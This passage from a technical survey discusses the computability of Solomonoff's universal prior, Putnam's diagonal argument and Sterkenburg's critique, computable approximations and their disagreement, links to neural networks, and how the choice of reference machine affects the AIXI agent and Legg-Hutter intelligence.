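A better predictor might apply Laplace's rule only to the bits that followed earlier copies of the latest bit. It would learn the alternating sequence, because every 0 there is followed by a 1. Against this predictor, the same construction produces 001 and then 0011 repeated forever. From the fifth bit onwards, each bit is the opposite of the bit two places earlier, so the predictor fails on a law of finite span, the kind that Carnap accepted. We could make the predictor look two bits back, but the construction would then produce another sequence that it never learns.

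Some computable predictors learn every deterministic law of finite span. Such laws generate sequences that eventually repeat, and a program can list all of those sequences. A mixture that gives them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is computable and learns each one. Carnap's restriction therefore avoids the conflict, but it excludes laws such as "red at exactly the prime-numbered positions". Someone who saw red at every prime-numbered position up to 1,000, and nowhere else, would surely expect it at position 1,009, the next prime. Putnam seems right that a theory of induction should account for this.

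The proof needs a small adjustment for predictors whose probabilities a program can approximate to any desired precision but not compute exactly. The program might never determine that two bits are equally probable, but it can always find a bit with a probability of at most 0.51. The correct bit's probability never rises above 0.51, so the predictor still cannot learn the pattern.

### Levin's way round the argument

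Levin's framework avoids this construction by widening the class of hypotheses. Sterkenburg explains this by analogy with functions on whole numbers. A function is total if it has a value for every input. Suppose a program could list exactly the total computable functions as f₀, f₁, f₂, …. The function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would then be total and computable, but it would differ from each fₙ at the input n, so it could not be on the list. Therefore no program can list exactly the total computable functions.

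A program can list all the partial computable functions, which may have no value for some inputs, by listing all possible programs. The function g, defined from this larger list, is itself on the list, say as number k. To compute g(k), its program must first compute g(k) and then add 1, so it runs forever. Since g(k) has no value, there is no contradiction.

The same contrast holds for probability assignments. If a program could list all the computable measures, a mixture over that list with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would be computable and would learn every computable pattern. Putnam's theorem rules out such a mixture, so no program can list all the computable measures. A program can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, however, and the universal mixture, which dominates them all, belongs to the class. In 1970 Levin and Alexander Zvonkin gave this as one of their reasons for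 introducing the class.

Putnam's construction no longer produces a computable sequence when we apply it to M. At each step, it needs a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. Estimates that only rise can show that a value exceeds a threshold, but they can never show that it doesn't.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses the resulting sequence to prove that M is not computable. If M were computable, some program, say one of 300 bits, would print the sequence, and M would give every initial segment a probability of at least 2^(−300). But each new bit at least halves the probability, so the first 301 bits have a probability of at most 2^(−301), which is a contradiction.

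Putnam believed that the hypothetico-deductive method could meet both his demands. A scientist using this method considers hypotheses in the order they are proposed, and predicts with the first one that fits all the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the scientist eventually adopts it and never abandons it. Sterkenburg builds on a reply by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour (1994), who pointed out that the method depends on an outside source of hypotheses. No program can supply all the computable patterns without also supplying faulty programs that stop giving predictions. A scientist who is certain to hear every computable pattern, and nothing else, therefore relies on an uncomputable source. A Bayesian who received hypotheses from that source would learn the same patterns, so Putnam's theorem is no more damaging to Carnap than to anyone else with an explicit method.

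### Why the predictions are harder to compute

A predictor needs the ratio M(xb)/M(x), not just the probability of a string. As with the normalised prior, estimates of this ratio can fall as well as rise. The table gives an invented example.

| Programs found so far | Estimate of M(x0) | Estimate of M(x) | Estimated probability of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| One more, which prints x1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
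| Another, which prints x0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

This shows only that one way of approximating the ratio can overshoot. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program can approximate all of M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof by contradiction, which assumes such a program exists and then builds a sequence as follows.

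1. Let the program estimate the probability of another 1 after runs of ones of every length, spending a little time on each in turn. Stop when some estimate passes 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "ones forever" is a computable pattern and M learns it.

2. Write down the run of ones that passed the test, followed by a 0.

3. Search again, this time for a run of ones to add to the string written so far, after which another 1 has a probability above 1/2. This search also succeeds, because "this string, then ones forever" is computable too. Add that run and another 0, and repeat this step without end.

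If the first three searches stopped at runs of three, five and four ones, the sequence would begin 111011111011110. A program can generate the whole sequence, so M's probability for the correct next bit must tend to 1. But the sequence contains infinitely many zeros, and M gave each one a probability below 1/2. The supposed program therefore cannot exist.

The earlier toy machine shows why the proof needs a universal prior. After a single 1, that machine gives another 1 a probability of 0.9, so the first search stops at once and the string becomes 10. Only the copying program can print this string, and it gives another 1 a probability of exactly 1/2 no matter how many 1s follow, so the second search never ends.

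Putnam actually stated his second demand in a weaker form, which covers this case. He required only that, for any computable pattern, one could compute how many further confirming instances would raise the probability of the next one above 1/2. Approximation from below is enough for this, because one can try longer and longer runs of instances until an estimate passes 1/2. Sterkenburg therefore treats the result about M's predictions as a consequence of Putnam's original argument.

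### Limit-computable predictions

M's predictions are limit-computable, because a program can keep dividing its current estimate of M(xb) by its current estimate of M(x), and the quotients converge to the right value. Leike compares this to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the right one if the program has run long enough, but in general nobody can tell whether it has. Leike regards limit-computability as the least one should require of an ideal, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot approximate anything that lacks it. The agent AIXI is not limit-computable in general.

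Normalising the prior does not make its predictions computable. The normalised probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1. Suppose a program could approximate each of them from below. Once its estimates for all the strings of that length added up to 0.999, none of them could be more than 0.001 too low. Running the program until the total was close enough to 1 would therefore give any desired precision, which would make the normalised prior computable. Putnam's theorem rules this out, because the normalised prior learns every computable pattern. The normalised prior therefore cannot be approximated from below, and its predictions remain limit-computable.

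Another way to deal with the missing probability is to keep only the programs that print forever and rescale their weights. This makes the prior harder to compute, because it requires knowing which programs never stop printing. Leike shows that for at least one universal machine the resulting prior is not even limit-computable.

### No higher level helps

Putnam's construction shows that no limit-computable predictor can learn every limit-computable pattern. So if we count all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods, because M's predictions are limit-computable, there is no best method among them, since the best would have to learn every such pattern. The construction uses an oracle, a device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. With this oracle, one could compute the probabilities of any limit-computable predictor and build the sequence that defeats it. That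 sequence is itself limit-computable, because a program without the oracle can treat each computation as running forever and revise its output if the computation halts.

There is an endless hierarchy of stronger oracles, each of which answers halting questions about machines equipped with the oracle before it. Each oracle defines a weaker notion of computability than the last. Sterkenburg points out that the two proofs together cover every level. Putnam's construction defeats predictors whose probabilities are computable with a given oracle, and the runs of ones defeat those whose predictions can be approximated from below with it.

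M does have a low total loss relative to every predictor whose prior is lower semicomputable. If those predictors were the only possible methods, M would be one of them and would do nearly as well as any other, as in Reichenbach's defence of induction. But in this argument, whether something counts as a method depends on how computable its prior is, while a person using it needs its predictions. If we instead require that a method's predictions can be approximated from below, M does not qualify.

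### A compromise or a failure

Defenders can present M as the best available compromise between Putnam's demands, because it learns every computable pattern and its predictions are limit-computable. The logician Jaakko Hintikka observed in 1965 that no optimal strategy of this kind could be computable, so it seems unfair to count M's incomputability against it.

Sterkenburg replies that one could equally well call M unsatisfactory both because its predictions are not computable and because its guarantees extend beyond computable measures to a class of semimeasures that nobody had a prior reason to care about. He argues that if computability is a requirement, there is no universal prediction method. He had already concluded in his doctoral thesis that the definition Solomonoff and Levin developed is not a universal prediction method, and that the argument it was meant to overcome shows this.

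The first half of this criticism is stronger than the second. Putnam asked for a method that learns at least the computable patterns, and M does. Its uncomputability is a more serious problem because a forecaster has to stop the approximation at some point and announce a probability. If she follows a computable rule for when to stop, her predictions are computable and Putnam's construction defeats them; otherwise, she has no explicit method.

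A follower of Keynes could drop the second demand, since a relation can be logical without being computable. In first-order logic, a program can confirm every valid entailment by searching through proofs, but no program can decide whether an arbitrary entailment is valid. Statements such as "M(x) is greater than 1/8" are similar, because a program can confirm each true one by finding enough programs for x. But no program can confirm every true statement about degrees of support, such as "x makes a 0 more than 80% probable", without also confirming some false ones. The partial entailment Keynes wanted is therefore harder to establish than the full entailment on which he modelled it.

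### The plain mixture

Sterkenburg asks why, if computability no longer matters, one should not use a simpler mixture of only the computable measures. Solomonoff proposed one in 1964 and noted that it was not computable. Its predictions converge to the true probabilities for every computable source. It loses no probability, so there is no leak to interpret as the end of the world or remove by normalising. Its assumption that a computable measure generates the data is also easier to understand than the assumption that a lower semicomputable semimeasure does.

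The predictions of such a mixture need not be harder to compute than M's. One can list all programs and treat each as a predictor. Its probabilities are used until the first string length at which it fails to give valid probabilities for every string, and a fair coin is used from that length on. Every item on the list is a computable measure, because a program that fails contributes only a finite table followed by coin tosses. The list also covers every computable measure, up to a constant factor. An oracle for the halting problem would be enough to compute a mixture over this list, so the mixture is limit-computable.

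M still has some advantages. One can approximate its probabilities for strings from below, which is impossible for the plain mixture for the same reason as for the normalised prior. M also has a simple definition in terms of random programs, and its close connection with program length makes it useful in the theory of randomness. But these advantages do not make its predictions easier to compute, and someone who wants only to learn from computable sources could use the plain mixture instead. She would still have to choose the weights of the measures in it, and a poor choice could make a blue emerald nearly certain after ten green ones, just as it can under M.

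## Computable approximations and the loss of universality

Solomonoff accepted that nobody can compute the universal prior, but he wrote in 1997 that it could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this defence to ideal epistemology, which describes how a perfect reasoner would form beliefs. No human meets that standard, but people can come closer to it. On this view, a forecaster should approximate the universal prior as well as her computer allows, and a faster computer should bring her closer.

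### Limits on length and time

The simplest approximation runs every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps, and adds up the weights of those that print the string. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a variant that keeps only the shortest program found so far. A program needs at least n steps to print n bits, so the step limit has to grow with the length of the string.

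Raising both limits without end recovers the exact prior, but a forecaster who stops at some point can't tell how much she has missed. On the modified toy machine described earlier, program 10 prints a single 1 and nothing more. If the forecaster doesn't know that it has stopped, she must allow for further output. The copying program gives the string 10 a probability of 0.03125, and program 10, with its weight of 1/4, might raise this to 0.28125 if its next output is 0. As far as she can tell, the probability of a 0 after the first 1 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, however long she waits.

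In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which avoids this problem by penalising running time as well as length. It is defined by a search that runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length ℓ, up to i bits, runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so an extra bit of length halves the time. The phase contributes 2^(−i) times the sum of the weights 2^(−ℓ) of the programs that print the string, and the speed prior is the total over all phases. A program that needs twice as many steps succeeds one phase later and contributes half as much. The speed prior is computable because running enough phases gives an estimate of any desired accuracy. For example, all the phases after the twentieth together contribute at most 2^(−20), so an estimate made after twenty phases is within a millionth of the true value.

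Because printing n bits takes at least n steps, the time penalty limits the speed prior of any string of n bits to 2/n. An endless run of ones therefore has probability zero, as it does under Carnap's c*. However, most of the lost probability is missing from the total rather than reassigned to strings with exceptions. Normalising restores it, and the law that every individual is F then has a positive probability again.

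### The dilemma

Defenders of the universal prior answer the objection about the reference machine by pointing out that different universal priors converge. They answer the objection about uncomputability by pointing to approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that they cannot use both answers, in four steps:

1. An approximation has to be computable, or nobody could use it. It should also be a probability measure, because a person whose probabilities don't add up will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

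2. Every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Putnam's construction produces one, since each new bit at least halves the probability.

3. Two approximations may exclude different sequences. Nothing prevents one of them from giving a positive probability to the sequence that defeats the other.

4. Two such approximations fail the condition of Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem, because one rules out something that the other considers possible. They may therefore disagree forever.

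An attempt to improve an approximation can produce this kind of disagreement. Let q be a computable approximation and D the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it. To repair the gap, we mix q with D, giving D a weight of 1%:

q′ = 0.99 × q + 0.01 × D.

Suppose the data follow D. After five bits, q′ assigns a probability of at least 24% to the data following D forever. This probability is at least 91% after ten bits and over 99.99% after twenty. q still assigns it probability zero, and never gives the next bit of D more than an even chance. The two approximations nearly agreed at the start, but after twenty bits they are almost as far apart as two probability measures can be.

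Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that this holds generally. If an event has positive probability under one measure and probability zero under another, the first measure also gives a positive probability to polarisation, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to 1 as shared evidence accumulates. In the example, q′ gives polarisation a probability of 1%, because polarisation occurs only if the data follow D. Once the data depart from D, q′ and q give identical predictions.

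Disagreement about the machine can become permanent in the same way. Let V be a machine that copies the rest of its input if the input starts with 0, and imitates an ordinary universal machine U if it starts with 1 followed by a million zeros. V is universal, and a forecaster who uses its full prior eventually learns that all emeralds are green, though only after seeing over a million green ones. Now suppose two forecasters each ignore any machine that takes more than 1,000 bits to select. The one who uses U quickly learns that emeralds are green. The one who uses V can only use its copying mode, so she gives green a probability of 1/2 forever.

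She would escape Putnam's construction if she raised her limit as the record grew, but any computable rule for raising it would leave her open to the construction again. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that agreeing on one natural machine would not be enough either, since two people could approximate that machine's prior in different ways and never converge.

### Possible ways out

One reply is that an approximation is only a calculating tool. A forecaster could adopt a universal prior as her actual prior and report her computer's output as an estimate of it, just as an engineer uses 3.14 for π without believing the two are equal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* grants that this would solve the problem if anyone could do it, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since the agent's behaviour would presumably reflect only a computable one. Also, the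 engineer can compute how far 3.14 is from π, whereas the forecaster cannot tell how far her estimate is from the probability she claims to hold. Even if she has such a prior, other people can compare only the probabilities she announces, and those need not converge with anyone else's.

A more promising reply is to restrict which approximations are acceptable. If all of them gave probability zero to the same events, their predictions would merge. The paper objects that they would then all exclude some of the same computable sequences from the start. Excluding those sequences is an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

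How much this assumption matters depends on what it excludes. Consider the normalised speed prior and the sequence D that Putnam's construction builds against it. The prior assigns the first n bits of D a probability of about 2^(−n) or less. If some program could print those bits quickly, their probability would be much higher. Any program that prints D must therefore take roughly twice as many steps with each extra bit, so a hundred bits would take about 10^30 steps, up to a constant factor. No scientist could use such a pattern to make a prediction, even if she discovered it. Putnam's own example, red at the prime-numbered positions, is easy to compute and does not raise this problem.

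A defender could therefore require only that every acceptable approximation give some weight to each source that can be computed within a generous time limit. If the actual source is one of these, all the approximations converge to its probabilities, with probability 1, and so agree in the long run. They may still polarise on data from slower sources. This position seems reasonable and answers most of the practical worry behind the dilemma. But the defender gives up the claim to learn every computable pattern, and must assume that the world is reasonably quick to compute, an assumption of the same kind as Keynes's principle of limited variety.

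Time limits do not resolve the disagreement about the next emerald. A program that prints ten greens and then blues is just as fast as one that prints only greens, so every reasonable limit allows both, and their relative weights still depend on the machine.

According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, none of this should trouble subjective Bayesians, who never expected priors to be free of assumptions about the world. It quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought two honest people could disagree without either reasoning badly.

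### Advice that excludes nothing

The machine V from the emerald example can be adapted to any computable predictor. After a 0, it uses the remaining coin tosses to produce sequences with exactly the probabilities that the chosen predictor gives them. After a 1 and a million zeros, it imitates U as before. If we ignore codes longer than 1,000 bits and normalise, we get the chosen predictor. We recover the universal prior of V if we raise the limit far enough.

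Sterkenburg uses an argument of this kind to show that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of some universal prior. This includes Carnap's c* and the measure that Carnap rejected because its user never learns from experience. The advice to approximate a universal prior therefore excludes no computable predictor. For the same reason, Sterkenburg thinks it uninformative to describe machine learning as gradually approaching Solomonoff's ideal, since one could say this whatever methods the field had developed. He allows that some researchers may have had the ideal in mind, but regards that as a question about their psychology.

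A defender can fix the reference machine before looking for approximations. This restores some content to the advice, but that content comes from the choice of machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one universal machine over another. Fixing the machine also leaves open how to divide limited computing time among programs. With a trillion steps available, a forecaster could run every 20-bit program for about a million steps, or every 30-bit program for about a thousand. Both plans lead to the same prior if the number of steps grows without limit, but this doesn't determine which plan predicts better with only a trillion.

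Sterkenburg concludes that the advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Defenders would add that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but measuring simplicity again requires choosing a code. Sterkenburg recommends that researchers instead examine the assumptions their methods inevitably rely on. His criticism is sound as a point about justification. Researchers can still get good ideas from an ideal, for example that a learner should be able to discover algorithms as well as frequencies, but they then have to test whether those ideas work in practice.

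### Neural networks

The universal prior has attracted new interest because of a puzzle about neural networks. A network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the numerical parameters that connect them. Large networks have enough parameters to fit almost any set of examples, including meaningless ones, yet they often do well on new cases. Several researchers have proposed that networks favour simple patterns, roughly as the universal prior does.

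Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose study Sterkenburg discusses, examined networks that learn Boolean functions. Such a function assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of yes-or-no inputs, so its outputs form a string of bits. They looked at how probable each function is when a network has random parameters, before training. These probabilities give a prior over functions, which changed little when they drew the parameters from a different distribution.

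Simple functions were far more probable than complex ones. A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ is a complexity measure based on how far Lempel–Ziv compression can shorten the function's string. Mingard and colleagues used K̃ as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and other complexity measures gave similar results. They suggest that if real data are simple in the same sense, this prior would help to explain why networks generalise well. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff's theory, since both include all hypotheses and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

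Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the comparison with Solomonoff adds anything. A prior that follows one compression method has a particular bias, and researchers still need to find out which data suit it. Lempel–Ziv exploits repetition, so it can't shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. A preference for strings that it compresses well is therefore much narrower than a preference for short programs. It is hard to tell from short strings which preference a network has. A function of seven inputs has a table of only 128 bits, fewer than the 893 bits of the Brainfuck interpreter mentioned earlier, so different reference machines could rank such functions very differently.

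Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the ability of a large enough network to approximate any function doesn't explain why networks work well, since histograms can do that too. As further evidence, they cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Picking settings at random until one fits the training data is therefore likely to produce one of these simpler functions. Narrow networks can encode small logical circuits, which are related to short programs but are not the same thing. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the bias extends to all short programs, and what it implies for the methods that engineers actually use to train networks.

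Young and Witbrock (2025) and Wan and Mei (2025) interpret language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. One reason for this comparison is that a trained model can learn a new pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tried to produce this ability directly. They trained networks on the output of random programs run with a time limit, which taught the networks to approximate Solomonoff's predictions without any real data.

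Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this training can't fully explain good performance on new inputs. Even if the examples come from the universal prior, the network must already favour some of the functions that fit them over others. They therefore recommend studying the biases networks have before training. The most informative tests would use patterns that have short programs but little repetition, because a learner that only looks for repetition would fail them.

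*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves an exact relation between the universal prior and a wide class of statistical models with adjustable parameters. A Bayesian who uses such a model places a prior over its parameters. The probability the model gives to the data, averaged over this prior, is called the evidence. Troiani and Murfet construct a single monotone machine that closely reproduces the evidence.

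1. The machine uses random input bits to choose a region of possible parameter values, with probabilities that match the Bayesian's prior.

2. It generates each observation using the parameter values at the centre of the current region.

3. As it continues, it narrows the region by further random choices, fast enough that the error in the natural logarithm of the probability is at most 1/t² at the t-th observation.

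These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however many observations there are. The machine's probability for any data is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence. Since the universal prior dominates this machine, the universal prior's total log loss exceeds the Bayesian's by at most a constant that depends on the length of the machine's code.

The theorem also connects program length with the learning coefficient, a measure of simplicity that researchers already apply to networks. In ordinary models the coefficient is half the number of parameters, but it can be smaller if some parameters are redundant. When the observations are independent and some technical conditions hold, learning the parameters from n observations takes at most about log₂ n bits times the coefficient. For a million observations, the bound is about 1,000 bits if the coefficient is 50 and about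 200 bits if it is 10.

This result shows that the universal prior predicts nearly as well as any such model, given enough data. Explaining the success of networks would require the converse, that a network predicts nearly as well as the universal prior. Troiani and Murfet do not claim this, and their paper contains no experiments on networks.

Ebtekar and colleagues make the most ambitious case for the ideal. They argue that the theory of program length provides the only known answer to where a learner's initial bias should come from, and conclude that explanations of how AI systems generalise should start from universal induction.

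However, Ebtekar and colleagues' guarantee for the predictor with a second input tape, described earlier, applies only to the uncomputable ideal. They note that any computable predictor can lose without limit to another that takes about the same time to compute and confidently makes the opposite predictions. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to a network that approximates the ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that AI systems with far more computing power than their rivals might aim for something close to this guarantee, but they leave the trade-off between computing time and data to other work.

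The guarantee also concerns performance relative to rivals, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal predictor might not be accurate. If a network does predict accurately, part of the explanation must be a fact about the data, such as that they contain patterns the network tends to find. Universal induction may be a useful baseline for measuring that tendency, but people would still have to learn by ordinary induction that the world contains such patterns.

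## What the choice of machine does to AIXI

A predictor with a bad reference machine makes a limited number of errors, because its guesses do not affect its data. An emerald is green or blue whatever anyone expects. In 2000 Hutter introduced AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal mixture to choose actions. AIXI's actions help to determine what it observes, so a bad reference machine can lead it to act on a false belief forever without seeing the evidence against it.

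### The definition

At each step, the agent AIXI chooses an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history.

An environment ν assigns a probability to every sequence of percepts, given the actions the agent takes, and no percept may depend on later actions. AIXI's hypotheses are the lower semicomputable environments. Its universal mixture has the same form as in prediction, except that the actions are now given:

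ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w_ν × ν(percepts | actions).

A universal machine also produces such a mixture if it can read the agent's actions and receives random bits as its program. As before, the probabilities may sum to less than one, but Leike and Hutter's results do not depend on how one interprets the missing probability.

The agent also needs a way to compare rewards at different times. A common choice is geometric discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed fraction γ. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards, the value of a policy is the expectation of

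(1 − γ) × (r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. If those rewards start only after ten steps without any, the value is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

Let V_ν^π(h) be the value of following policy π in environment ν after history h. AIXI is the policy that maximises V_ξ^π(h) after every history. Such a policy exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts and the discount weights have a finite sum. If two actions tie for the highest value, AIXI may take either.

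### Actions the agent never tries

Suppose lever A pays 0.5 at every pull. Lever B pays either 1 at every pull or nothing at all, and the agent gives the first possibility a probability p. With γ = 0.9, staying with A is worth 0.5. An agent that tries B and finds it empty loses one step's reward and goes back to A, so trying B is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 0.5.

This exceeds 0.5 if p is above 1/11. An agent with p = 0.2 pulls B and learns the truth. If p = 0.05, the agent never pulls B, and because both hypotheses predict the same rewards from A, p stays at 0.05. If B's reward is in fact 1, the agent gets half the reward it could have had at every step, although it predicts each of its percepts perfectly.

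The bounds on a predictor's log loss still apply to the percepts an agent receives. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) state in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if an agent follows any policy π in any environment in the class, then with probability 1 the mixture's predictions of all future percepts under π merge with the true probabilities, and the mixture's estimate of π's value converges to the true value. This is the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins again. It covers only the policy the agent follows, so an agent with a wrong belief about lever B gets no correction unless it pulls the lever.

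An agent that considers only its next reward avoids some of this trouble. Hutter proved that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is a single step, because later losses then cannot outweigh the reward for the more probable guess. With longer horizons, AIXI's choices also depend on the probabilities the prior assigns to the outcomes of untried actions, and those probabilities depend on the reference machine.

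### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter first construct a machine on which AIXI has no reason to prefer any action. They assume that the agent has a lifetime of m steps and that later rewards don't count. The agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and U is an ordinary universal machine. A second machine, U′, treats its first m input bits as a key. It runs U on the rest of the input, but reverses the agent's nth action whenever the nth bit of the key is 1.

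U′ is universal, because a key of m zeros makes it behave exactly like U. Since all keys are equally probable, the actions that reach U are uniformly random, whatever the agent does. The percepts are therefore independent of the agent's actions throughout its lifetime, so every policy has the same value.

In a simple environment, action 0 might give a reward of 1 and action 1 a reward of 0. On U′, each action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. If the agent takes action 0 and receives a reward, it can infer the first bit of the key, but this doesn't help it choose the next action, which depends on a different bit. AIXI's behaviour therefore depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

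This machine is easy to criticize because its shortest program has more than m bits, and because the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. The next construction is harder to criticize.

### The dogmatic prior

Take any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν with two rules:

- As long as all the agent's actions agree with π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does.
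- From the agent's first departure from π, ν returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever.

They call an endless reward of 0 hell. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can compute what π would do at each step and approximate ξ from below. So ν is one of AIXI's hypotheses, and by the mixing lemma

ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

is a universal mixture for any fraction ε above zero. We can set ε = 0.01 and compare the agent's options after a history in which it has followed π so far.

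1. Until now, ν and ξ have given every percept the same probability, so the percepts have not changed the odds between them. These are still 100 to 1. The share of ν is 100/101 and the share of ξ is 1/101.

2. If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ also agree about all future rewards. The value of π under ξ′ is therefore the same as its value under ξ alone, which we can call v.

3. If the agent departs from π, its value under ν is 0. Under ξ it is at most 1, since no value exceeds 1. The value under a mixture is the average of the values under its components, weighted by their current shares, so departing is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, whatever the agent does later.

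4. The best plan that begins with π's next action is worth at least v. If v is above 0.01, π's action is therefore the only optimal one.

The table shows the comparison for a policy with v = 0.2.

| Component | Share | Keep to π | Depart from π |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν | 100/101 | 0.2 | 0 |
| ξ | 1/101 | 0.2 | at most 1 |
| Mixture ξ′ | | 0.2 | at most 0.0099 |

The same argument applies at every later step as long as π's value under ξ stays above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology π. AIXI deviates only if the reward it expects from following π becomes so low that it would lose almost nothing by deviating.

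The prior that predicted a blue emerald after ten green ones also gave 99% of its weight to one contrived hypothesis, but a green eleventh emerald would refute that hypothesis. Nothing refutes ν while the agent follows π. On such histories, ξ′ gives every string of percepts 0.505 times the probability that ξ gives it, so the total log loss of ξ′ exceeds that of ξ by less than one bit. After the first percept, the two make identical predictions. AIXI can therefore predict as well as any universal predictor and still receive a reward of 0.02 per step when a lever would give it 1.

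A small enough ε keeps AIXI from departing from π early on, even if ξ underestimates π's value. With γ = 0.9, all rewards after step 44 together contribute less than 0.01 to the value at the start. There are finitely many histories of up to 44 steps, and π has a positive value under ξ after each of them, so some ε is smaller than all these values. With that ε, AIXI follows π for at least 44 steps in any environment, including uncomputable ones, and earns within 0.01 of what π earns. If the agent's lifetime is finite, π need not be computable, because a finite table can store all its actions.

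Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each error. A policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns 1/3 per bit on average. With the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI also earns 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. In a casino, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI at any slot machine with a positive expected payout, no matter how much more the next machine pays on average.

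The construction also works against other Bayesian agents, provided their hypotheses include environments that react in this way and someone can choose the weights freely. It fails against an agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic Markov decision processes if the agent also looks further ahead as time passes. In such an environment, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and no action cuts the agent off from any state for good, which rules out a hell that the agent can never leave. The Bayes-optimal policy then eventually earns as much as the best policy.

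### Short compilers

Hutter's condition for a natural group of machines was that each can simulate the others after a short prefix. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the prefixes for their two constructions. K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself. The bounds in the middle column also include a small constant.

| Machine | Prefix that makes U imitate it | Prefix that makes it imitate U |
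|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The condition excludes the known machine for the indifference prior if the agent lives long enough, since a million-step lifetime requires a million-bit prefix. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the prefix in the last column has only 7 bits. One such machine runs U if its first seven input bits are ones and otherwise imitates ν. It gives ξ a share of 1/128 while the agent follows π, so departing from π is worth at most 0.0078.

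The prefix in the other direction has to describe U, π and ε. If π is "always take action 0", which might mean doing nothing, its description is very short. K(U) can also be small, as Tromp's 232-bit interpreter shows. A few hundred bits could be enough, fewer than a Brainfuck interpreter takes in his language. If the condition admits machines that differ as much as two very small programming languages, it also admits a machine on which AIXI does nothing.

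A seven-bit prefix guarantees that a predictor loses at most seven bits in total from choosing the wrong machine, but it guarantees nothing about AIXI's reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Their proposal is that anyone searching for a natural machine should count Leike and Hutter's own as unnatural.

We cannot forbid priors that give high probability to severe punishment for some actions, either. Walking off a cliff departs from a good policy and does end all further reward, and an agent that gave such outcomes almost no weight would not last long. The dogmatic prior attaches the punishment to the wrong actions, and the agent cannot know which actions those are before it has evidence about the world.

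### Legg-Hutter intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined a policy's intelligence as its value in all the environments in a broad class, weighted by the universal prior. In the form that Leike and Hutter use, the score is

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w_ν × V_ν^π = V_ξ^π,

where all the values are those at the start, before any history. The idea is that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains both hell and its opposite, heaven, which pays 1 forever.

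AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value under the mixture ξ, so it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same mixture. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI may rank near the bottom.

A table can store what the lowest-earning policy under ξ does in every history of up to 44 steps. An agent that follows this table and then always takes action 0 has a computable policy, and with γ = 0.9 its score is within 0.01 of the minimum. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI earn within another 0.01 of this policy in every environment. AIXI with that prior therefore scores within 0.02 of the minimum, although it would have the top score on the measure defined by its own prior.

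One can also keep the agent fixed and change the measure used to score it. Let a be the first action that a particular AIXI takes. Define an environment in which a leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven, and give it 99% of the weight in a new universal mixture. On the new measure this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards. For a suitable machine, the policy "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

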